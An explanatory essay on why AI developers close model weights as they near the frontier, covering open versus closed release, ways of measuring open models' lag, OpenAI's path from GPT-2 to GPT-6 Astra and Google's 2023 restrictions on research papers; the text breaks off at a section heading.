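# Precedents for closing AI model weights near the frontier, from OpenAI to Meta

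## What does it mean to close model weights, and what counts as near the frontier?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of weights or more, and they determine what it writes in response to a request. They are expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who gets a copy of the finished weights has the result of that spending without having paid for it.

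For each new model, a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep the weights closed and offer hosted access, where the weights stay on its own servers and people send requests through an app or a programming interface (API).

Several companies that once published freely have since withheld weights or research, or tightened their terms. OpenAI did so after its 2019 model GPT-2, Google did in 2023, and Stability AI, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba did later. One explanation, which doesn't fit every case, is that openness suits a company that is behind, and that the company drops it on reaching the frontier, meaning the level of the best models available to the public at that date. Alibaba and Meta both closed flagship models but later published the weights of large models, and several Chinese developers came close to the frontier and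 kept publishing.

### What changes when weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences between open-weight and closed models. More people can use an open-weight model, they can adapt it more deeply, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take the model back or see what people do with it.

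Running a model locally matters to a hospital or bank that is not allowed to send its records to an outside company. Being able to adapt the model matters to a much wider group. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can teach it legal drafting or a language its developer neglected, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can weaken those safeguards by accident without noticing. A company that offers only hosted access can respond to abuse by blocking an account or changing the model for every user at once, whereas one that has published its weights can post a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

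Not everyone who has a model's weights can run it, because the largest models do not fit on a home computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of such models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, as they explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But cloud companies also run open-weight models for paying customers, so users do not need to own the hardware.

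A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers post open models, can delete the files, which stops many casual users, but other people still have their copies. Tse and colleagues point out that only the decision to keep a model closed can be reversed later. So when people say that a company "closed" its models, they mean that it did not publish the next one. A change of policy becomes visible only when a new model arrives, so observers get one data point a year from a company that releases one big model a year.

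Weights can also become public through a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). A leak has much the same practical effect as publication, but it isn't evidence that the developer was willing to publish.

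### Weights, licences and research

A developer can restrict three things independently: the weights, the licence terms and the published research. The word "open" blurs them.

The licence governs what people may do with weights they have downloaded. Some developers use a standard permissive licence with few conditions, while others write a custom licence that might bar commercial use or exclude companies above a certain revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists Command A, a March 2025 model from the Canadian company Cohere, as open-weight for non-commercial use only. Licences do little to stop people who intend to break them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. A custom licence mostly constrains companies with something to lose in court, so it protects revenue better than it prevents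 misuse.

Published research means the papers, code and data descriptions that explain how a developer built a model. Solaiman treats these separately from access to the model because they make the model easier for others to replicate. A rival laboratory training its own system may well learn more from a detailed technical paper than from the weights. Developers that publish weights tend to disclose more. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. On the indicators covering data, labour and computing power, the three developers that published weights averaged 53 percent and the other seven 9 percent. Yet Stability AI, which published its weights, scored one point lower overall than OpenAI, which had not published GPT-4's. With only three open developers in the sample, the averages are weak evidence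 of a general pattern.

Solaiman arranged methods of release on a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted, API and downloadable access in between. The arrangements that recur in the history of closing model weights fit on a similar scale. Staged release is hard to place because it moves along the scale over time.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from the model, no weights | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
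| Tiered release | Weights of smaller or older models; hosted access to the flagship | Google, with open Gemma and closed Gemini models |
| Staged release | Weights in steps, smaller versions first | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Custom licence | Weights, with the developer's own limits on use | Meta's Llama 4 |
| Permissive licence | Weights, with few limits on use | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
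| Open source | Weights, training code and detailed information about the data, for any use | EleutherAI's GPT-J comes close |

Staged and tiered release look alike in the early months, when only the small versions are public. A staged release eventually makes the full model public, but a tiered policy can keep the best model closed indefinitely. A company with a tiered policy might publish a dozen models a year, none of them near the frontier. The flagship, the most capable model a developer has released at a given date, is therefore the one to watch.

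Most open-weight models are not open source by the leading definition, though companies and journalists often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. It also requires developers to release what a person would need to make serious changes: the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must describe data they cannot legally share, but need not release it. Weights alone don't meet the definition, as the Open Source Initiative explains in a separate comparison, and a custom licence that limits use doesn't either. Meta's Llama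 models fail on both grounds because they have a restrictive licence and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, come without training code.

### Measuring distance from the frontier

The frontier moves, so whether a developer is near it depends on the date. There is no agreed numerical threshold for "near". Tse and colleagues apply their guidelines to models that "approach or match the current frontier" in risky areas, but they don't specify how close a model must be.

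Measuring how near a model is to the frontier requires an index, a single score computed from many tests. Suppose closed models set records on a hypothetical index of 100 on 1 January, 104 on 1 March, 108 on 1 June and 120 on 1 August. The best open-weight model, released on 1 June, scores 100, and its successor, released on 1 August, scores 108.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
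|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 108 | 100 | 8 | 5 (a closed model first scored 100 on 1 January) |
| 1 August | 120 | 108 | 12 | 2 (a closed model first scored 108 on 1 June) |

Between June and August, open-weight models got closer to closed models in months but fell further behind in points. The lag in months is the time since a closed model first matched the best open model's current score, while the gap in points is how far ahead closed models are today. A single big release, like the jump to 120, immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the date on which a closed model first scored 108. More generally, the faster the frontier climbs, the more points each month of lag represents.

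Each lag in the table runs from the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached the open model's score to the open model's release date, the rule used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Epoch AI instead takes the best open-weight model so far on each day and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Ignoring statistical error, Epoch AI's rule would cut the invented lags to three months and zero, because the closed record stayed at 100 until March and at 108 until August.

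The measured lag also depends on how statistical error is treated. Epoch AI reruns its index many times on resampled test results and counts the open model as level if it wins at least 5 percent of the comparisons. If it had required a clearly higher score, its estimate for early 2026 would have been six months instead of four. Lags calculated under different rules are therefore not comparable, even when both are in months.

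These figures probably make open-weight models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading closed laboratories do not always release their strongest systems. The gap also depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

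The better unit depends on the question. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cares about the lag in months because that is how long defenders with access to the best closed systems have to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A customer choosing between two models today is more likely to notice the gap in points.

Most published figures compare the best open-weight model in the world with the best closed one. Finding out whether a developer closes its weights as it catches up requires comparing that developer's own flagship, open or closed, with the frontier. If the company behind the best open-weight model closes its next one, the gap between open and closed models may widen even though the company has moved closer to the frontier.

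### Three versions of the claim

The statement that openness recedes near the frontier can mean at least three things, and the same evidence can bear on them differently.

The strict version is that developers at the frontier do not publish the weights of their flagship models. A single flagship with published weights would refute it, provided that the model matched the best of its day. The strict version doesn't cover whether developers used to publish weights, so a company that never published any fits it without having closed anything.

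In the trend version, each developer publishes less as its lag behind the frontier shrinks. Testing this requires observing the same developer at two or more distances from the frontier. Solaiman offered early evidence of a related pattern. Closed and limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2's staged release, and models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) were generally more open than bigger ones. But those comparisons are between different companies, and the large ones may simply have been more secretive from the start. Size is also only a rough substitute for capability.

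Under the one-way version, what is closed stays closed. Whether that holds depends largely on what counts as reopening. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and two days later released its flagship GPT-5 through hosted access only. Publishing the gpt-oss models reversed a policy of publishing no weights but left the flagship closed. Publishing an old flagship after newer models have overtaken it is a weaker reversal than publishing the current one.

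Suppose a developer closes its flagship model's weights on reaching the frontier, then falls behind and starts publishing weights again. This would make the one-way version false but support the trend version, because the developer became less open as it reached the frontier and more open as it fell behind. Reopening the flagship's weights while still at the frontier would count against all three versions.

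Comparing these cases requires four facts about each developer: its distance from the frontier when it made the decision, what it restricted, the reason it gave, and any later reversal. The date matters because a model that looks weak now may have led the field when its developer withheld it. The restriction may apply to the weights, the licence or the research, and a company can loosen one while tightening another.

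The stated reason is the hardest of the four to use, because a company wants its decision to look good and the same decision often serves both safety and profit. A safety reason is more credible if the company gave it at the time and backed it with evidence of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. It is less credible if the company published a comparable model soon afterwards, once its commercial position had changed.

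## Why did OpenAI stop publishing its main models after GPT-2?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, and promised to share its research widely. It published the weights of its first two GPT models, in 2018 and 2019, and has withheld the weights of every flagship model since. OpenAI is the earliest precedent and probably the best documented, because Musk sued it in 2024 and the case made thousands of pages of emails, texts and contracts public. The case also revealed that two of the founders had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. The timing seems to have depended more on its need for money and on its rivals than on how dangerous each model was.

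### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-1, from 2018, had about 120 million parameters, and anyone could download it from the start. GPT-2 used the same design but was more than ten times as large, and OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages. Given a headline, it could write a news story with invented quotations. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 with a paper describing four versions, but published only the smallest. It let a few journalists try the model. It said it was holding back the larger versions for fear of misuse, such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

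The other three versions followed in order of size.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper on all four versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

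*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, then worked at OpenAI and later wrote the study that arranged release methods on a gradient. Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more coherently, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful for disinformation. Each stage gave it a few months to watch how people used a smaller version before it released a larger one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Stanford researchers, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

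OpenAI also gave four research groups early access under non-commercial agreements. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. They gave the three larger versions the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each write 20 continuations, and showed people the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two largest versions, the figure was around 75 percent, which was not statistically different from the figure for the real article. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain used a script to choose the stories, and going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters again made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. On this evidence, the 774-million version that OpenAI released in August was nearly as persuasive as the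 full model it released three months later.

The results on detection were mixed. A simple detector correctly classified 88 percent of texts when the machine-written ones came from the smallest version of GPT-2, but only 74 percent when they came from the largest. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built from another language model, RoBERTa, reached about 95 percent on the largest version. "Defending Against Neural Fake News," which introduced GROVER, a similar model designed to write and detect fake news, had argued that large text generators should be released because they were the best detectors of their own output. But Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors based on RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, beat detectors of equal capacity based on GPT-2. If they were right, people building detectors needed GPT-2's outputs more than its weights.

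OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums for signs of misuse and found no direct cases. People discussed misusing the model after the February announcement, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. According to the report, well-resourced groups, such as those working for governments, would have been much harder to spot. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of the partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology.

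Many researchers had thought from the start that OpenAI was too cautious. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, and called the decision the "opposite of open". The online magazine *The Gradient* published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the full model. The letter compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which did little lasting damage because everyone knows that pictures can be faked.

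OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 to itself for long, because its papers explained how to build it. A student at the Technical University of Munich made a replica but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University spent roughly $50,000 on computing to make their own replica, which they published in August 2019. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since anyone motivated enough could reproduce the results.

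By November, the marginal risk of publishing the largest version was small, and OpenAI published it. The company had given a safety reason for the delay, gathered evidence, and changed course when the evidence was reassuring. That makes GPT-2 a fairly good example of a sincere safety delay. The delay also cost OpenAI little money, because it wasn't selling GPT-2. Solaiman noted in 2023 that some researchers still recommended staged release, but OpenAI had not repeated it with GPT-3.

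### GPT-3 becomes a product

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, it was also looking for money. In March 2019 it announced a company, controlled by the non-profit, whose investors could earn returns up to a cap. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. According to a court filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by the journalist Alex Heath in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion but settled on $1 billion, partly in the hope that the smaller sum would push OpenAI to commercialise.

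GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a detailed paper about it, but from June that year offered the model only through an API. It gave three reasons at the time: sales would pay for its research, the model was too big for most people to run, and an API would let it respond to misuse. The model's size was a reason to offer a service, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights from the universities and companies that could have run it. Being able to cut off abusers is a real advantage of an API, but if safety had been its main concern, OpenAI could have published GPT-3 once comparable models were available, as it had with GPT-2. It has since published the weights of much more capable models but not GPT-3's, so fear of what GPT-3 can do may explain the decision in 2020 but not why the model is still closed.

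In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, complained in public that this seemed like the "opposite of open", the words Anandkumar had used about GPT-2. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a text message that Altman sent him in October. Altman saw no way for OpenAI to compete with Google's DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and thought Microsoft was the best way to get the money with the least compromise. He explained that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but that OpenAI was still free to release its work itself, for example through API access. Musk replied that OpenAI should at least change its name.

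Microsoft's rights grew with its investment. According to Musk's lawyers, whose account Heath also quotes, the 2019 licence covered a single model. In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion and gained the right to commercialise any model that OpenAI developed during the agreement, short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks. A 2023 agreement extended this to all of OpenAI's pre-AGI intellectual property. The lawyers had an interest in making OpenAI look controlled by Microsoft, and their summary doesn't show that Microsoft could stop OpenAI from publishing. But if OpenAI had published a flagship model's weights, any cloud company could have sold access to the model without paying OpenAI or Microsoft.

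### GPT-4 and the end of detailed papers

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI withheld details of the research as well as the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's general type and says that it was trained on public and licensed data and that human feedback shaped its answers. It omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, how OpenAI assembled the data, and the training method. It explains these omissions only briefly, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

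The GPT-4 Technical Report is mostly about results. For instance, it shows that OpenAI could forecast an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from trial models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but a reader could not use the report to repeat the forecast. Students had been able to copy GPT-2 from OpenAI's papers, but nobody could copy GPT-4 from this report.

OpenAI was well ahead when it made this decision. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, while the best language model from another developer scored 70.7. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the scores were 67.0 and 26.2 percent, although an outside system that adapted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for programming reached 65.8. These are OpenAI's own comparisons, but the lead is too large to be explained by how it presented the results. Of all OpenAI's decisions, this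 one best fits the claim that developers become less open near the frontier.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, explained the decision the next day in an interview with the journalist James Vincent. He mainly cited competition, saying that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was a less pressing reason for the moment, but would become more important as models grew powerful enough to do great harm. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing powerful AI was unwise.

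### What the founders wrote in private

Sutskever had held a version of this view since January 2016, the month after OpenAI's launch. That month Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk to object to the praise for open-source AI, which he thought dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI (Fortune, 2024). He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and he thought OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

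OpenAI published this exchange itself in March 2024, soon after Musk first sued. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, notes that OpenAI published more that December. A company defending a lawsuit picks the emails that help it, but this one later appeared among the trial exhibits with the same content.

In 2016, Sutskever gave safety as the reason, arguing that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use it to build an unsafe AI. In 2023, he put competition first and safety second. He also called the early openness a mistake, though in 2016 he had called it the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless he regretted how much OpenAI had promised in public. When the founders drafted the launch announcement,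 Musk wrote that its whole point was to attract top talent, and his draft admitted that the pay was low. As a new laboratory, OpenAI could not match Google's salaries, but it could offer researchers the freedom to publish. In that respect, it fits the idea that openness suits a company that is behind.

Exhibits from the 2026 trial, all listed by The Verge, add to the emails that OpenAI had chosen to publish. In late 2015, before the launch, Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and later a rule requiring the board's consent for technology that might endanger humanity. The founders therefore never meant to publish unconditionally. In May 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that he did not object to companies keeping AI proprietary and that OpenAI might itself earn revenue one day. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI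 for Musk's company Tesla, warned that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google. He thought publishing its research might even make things worse, since Google could copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale. Musk passed this on to Brockman and Sutskever and told them Karpathy was right.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to the public to be open. According to The Decoder's summary, Musk's complaint was that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for commercial rather than safety reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's courtroom blog, adds that Musk planned to appeal.

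### An early plan, or the cost of training?

The 2016 email could be read as evidence that OpenAI planned everything that followed. The company's public charter of April 2018 also supports that reading. In it, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future, which gave readers reason to expect restrictions like GPT-2's staged release.

But Sutskever's email doesn't explain why GPT-3 was the turning point. He named no capability, date or test at which OpenAI would close, so the email is compatible with closing in 2018, in 2020 or never. He also referred to getting close to AGI, and few people thought GPT-3 was close. The email does rule out the idea that money corrupted a laboratory that had meant to stay open forever.

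Cost better explains why OpenAI stopped publishing its main models. By Karpathy's later estimate, the final training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in computing, and OpenAI had taken in around $33 million in 2017, most of it donations. It could afford to give GPT-2 away, but the founders worried that it could not afford to keep competing with Google. Musk wrote in December 2018 that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year. Altman told the jury in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise what OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He was defending himself, but he had made much the same argument in a text to Musk in 2020, before there was a lawsuit.

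An exhibit from before the launch also supports this reading. In December 2015, Altman drafted a sentence for the announcement saying that OpenAI, having no financial obligations, could focus on spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. OpenAI took on financial obligations in 2019, and its next main model, GPT-3, was the first whose weights it never published.

Cost explains why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, but not why it hid the details of GPT-4 from other researchers, who were not going to buy access either way. Explaining that secrecy requires the fear of rivals that Karpathy described in 2018 and Sutskever in 2023. OpenAI gave the same reason in its closing argument, according to KTVU's summary, which says the company moved away from open source to avoid speeding up its competitors and dropped the words "open source" from its founding certificate in 2022. Most likely, the founders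 decided early on that closing was permissible, and investors and competitors later influenced when it happened.

### CLIP, Whisper and a plan to undercut Stability AI

OpenAI kept publishing some weights after GPT-2. In 2021 it released CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and in 2022 Whisper, which transcribes speech. *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's case for open models, lists both alongside GPT-2 as part of a tradition. Many developers built on CLIP and Whisper, but neither could replace the language models that OpenAI was selling.

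In 2022 OpenAI's leaders considered publishing a model much closer to their main product. On 1 October Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on an ordinary person's computer, and to do so before Stability AI or anyone else. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new companies to raise money. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the lawsuit.

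In texts between his colleagues that year, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and not doing enough to hurt Stability. Mira Murati, a senior executive, also thought that reaching more developers would reduce competition in the long run, but she didn't want to rush out a model within weeks just because Stability was about to publish one. None of the messages Heath quotes mention safety.

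OpenAI never released that model. The episode shows that competition can push a company towards publishing as well as away from it. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, and Altman was willing to give away its equivalent if that hindered a newcomer. OpenAI had already shown GPT-4 to its board that summer, so it would have kept a large lead.

### gpt-oss, a partial return

Altman discussed the subject in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. He said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, and that it was not the highest priority.

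On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months, and The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions* reported that it would come without limits on use. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, explained that customers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Hosted access serves such customers badly, so OpenAI was giving up less revenue than it might seem.

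OpenAI also made a political argument in a submission to the White House that March. It called the choice between open and closed AI false, and said that having both would encourage people to build on "American rails". Developers who couldn't get good open weights from an American company might well have used DeepSeek's.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Altman said they were the result of billions of dollars of research (Fortune, 2025). So high costs do not by themselves stop a company from publishing weights. They seem to matter when the weights would compete with the product that has to earn the money back.

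The gpt-oss models were good but not OpenAI's best. The larger one has about 120 billion parameters and performs about as well as o4-mini, Heath reported in *OpenAI releases a free GPT model that can run on your laptop*. OpenAI had released o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, less than four months earlier, together with the stronger o3. Even after OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, it did worse than o3 on tests of those risks, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. So gpt-oss was less than four months behind o4-mini, but it did not match o3, the flagship in April, let alone GPT-5, which replaced o3 as the flagship in August, within days of the gpt-oss release. OpenAI had moved from publishing no language models to publishing some and keeping its strongest ones closed.

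On 22 April 2026, OpenAI also released the weights of a very different kind of model, Privacy Filter, which finds names, addresses, passwords and other personal data in a text so that a user can remove them. The Decoder explains that it labels the words in a document and cannot write new ones. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter* gives the model's size as about 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the largest GPT-2, and its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence.

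OpenAI lists none of the models it released from 9 July to 4 November 2026 as open-weight. They include GPT-5.6, several versions of GPT-6, and GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out on 3 September. According to *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, OpenAI offered Astra first to approved business customers and then through the API and paid ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "critical" cybersecurity abilities, meaning it could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human help. That is a much stronger safety reason for keeping weights closed than OpenAI had for GPT-3. OpenAI also charges API customers $50 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that Astra writes, so it would have a commercial reason to keep the weights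 closed even if the model were harmless.

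## What did Google stop sharing in 2023?

In 2023 Google restricted its research papers because it worried that OpenAI could copy what it published. The weights of its largest language models had been closed since 2021. Karpathy had worried in 2018 that Google could copy OpenAI's published work in the same way. Google had better reason to worry, because OpenAI had built its GPT models on a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

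### What Google gave away

The 2017 design is the Transformer, a type of neural network that uses the surrounding words to work out what each word means. The T in GPT stands for it. Google researchers described it in the paper *Attention Is All You Need* and released their code.

A year later, Google introduced BERT, a model that learned by filling in missing words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT scored 80.5 against 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT-1. Google published the code and the weights. With those weights, anyone could reproduce the paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, an AI processor that Google rents out.

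Google's next big release, T5, treated every task, from translation to summarising, as reading one text and writing another. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) released the code, the weights and about 750 gigabytes of cleaned-up web text with *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still holding back when the T5 paper appeared in October 2019. The two decisions are not directly comparable, because OpenAI feared fluent open-ended writing and Google hadn't built T5 for that. Still, BERT and T5 both set records and Google released both, so the strict version of the claim, that developers at the frontier don't publish the weights of their flagships, was false in 2018 and 2019.

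Google then stopped publishing the weights of its biggest models. It withheld those of LaMDA, a conversation model announced in May 2021, and PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters announced in April 2022. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which draws on research done inside Google in 2022, LaMDA stayed internal at that time, and Google offered PaLM only to selected researchers, through a limited API, from March 2023.

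Outsiders could still read about both in detail. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gave the model's size (137 billion parameters), its number of layers, the volume of its training text (1.56 trillion words) and the 57.7 days it took to train on 1,024 chips. It also reported that the model fell short of human performance on safety and on making claims that a reliable source would support. That is a good reason to keep a chatbot away from the public, but a weaker reason to keep the weights from researchers, since Google could have shared them under an agreement, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

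### Products before papers

In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told his staff in February about a new policy of holding back papers until Google had a chance to use the findings in its own products. The report, summarised in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, relied on people familiar with the meeting. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019 and was concerned that some had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

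OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than three months before Dean's announcement. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". OpenAI already had the Transformer, so the new policy could only protect Google's later discoveries.

On this account, Google meant to delay papers, not necessarily to suppress them. The dates of its big papers are consistent with this. Google published the LaMDA paper 14 months before it released its first chatbot, Bard, which ran on LaMDA, and the PaLM paper 11 months before it opened the limited API. It published the PaLM 2 paper and launched the product in the same month, May 2023. The order had clearly changed, though one model is weak evidence for a policy.

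### PaLM and PaLM 2 compared

The PaLM 2 report was also much less informative than the PaLM paper. Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), and *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, give the main facts about PaLM. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) goes through Google's disclosures about PaLM 2's training data item by item, and Synced (2023) covers PaLM 2's size and computing.

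| Item | PaLM, April 2022 | PaLM 2, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | No figure; significantly fewer than PaLM |
| Amount of training text | 780 billion tokens | No figure; more than PaLM |
| Sources of the text | Web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, social media conversations, and code in 24 programming languages | Web pages, books, code, mathematics and conversations |
| Languages | 22 percent of the text not in English | The most frequent languages, with their shares |
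| Architecture | A Transformer with seven listed changes | A Transformer trained on a mixture of objectives |
| Computing | 6,144 chips, used at 57.8 percent of their capacity | No figure; more than PaLM |
| Weights | Not published | Not published |

Google said it had filtered PaLM 2's data for personal information, quality and duplicates, but Soldaini and colleagues found that it gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. Google was generally vague, with languages the main exception. This soon affected what other research reported. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) describes experiments on both PaLM and PaLM 2. It covers PaLM's parameters, tokens, data sources and chips, but has only one sentence on PaLM 2, about the type of model, how Google trained it and what it does better.

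The missing numbers matter because they would show a rival how Google had used its computing power. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For PaLM that is 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Readers could not do the same calculation for PaLM 2 from Google's report.

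The news channel CNBC soon obtained the figures anyway. According to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. If so, training took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as for PaLM, and Google had gone from 1.4 tokens per parameter to more than ten. Google did share the general lesson that the amount of data matters at least as much as the size of the model, but not the exact recipe.

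Computing reports that Google, like OpenAI with GPT-4 two months earlier, cited competition as its reason for not disclosing more. The two companies were about equally secretive. In the index by Bommasani and colleagues, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 both scored 20 percent on data and 14 percent on computing power, though PaLM 2 scored higher on methods, with 75 percent to GPT-4's 50. Fox Business suggests that companies may also fear lawsuits over copyrighted training material. That could explain why Google was vague about the sources of its text, but not why it hid the number of parameters.

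### A six-month embargo

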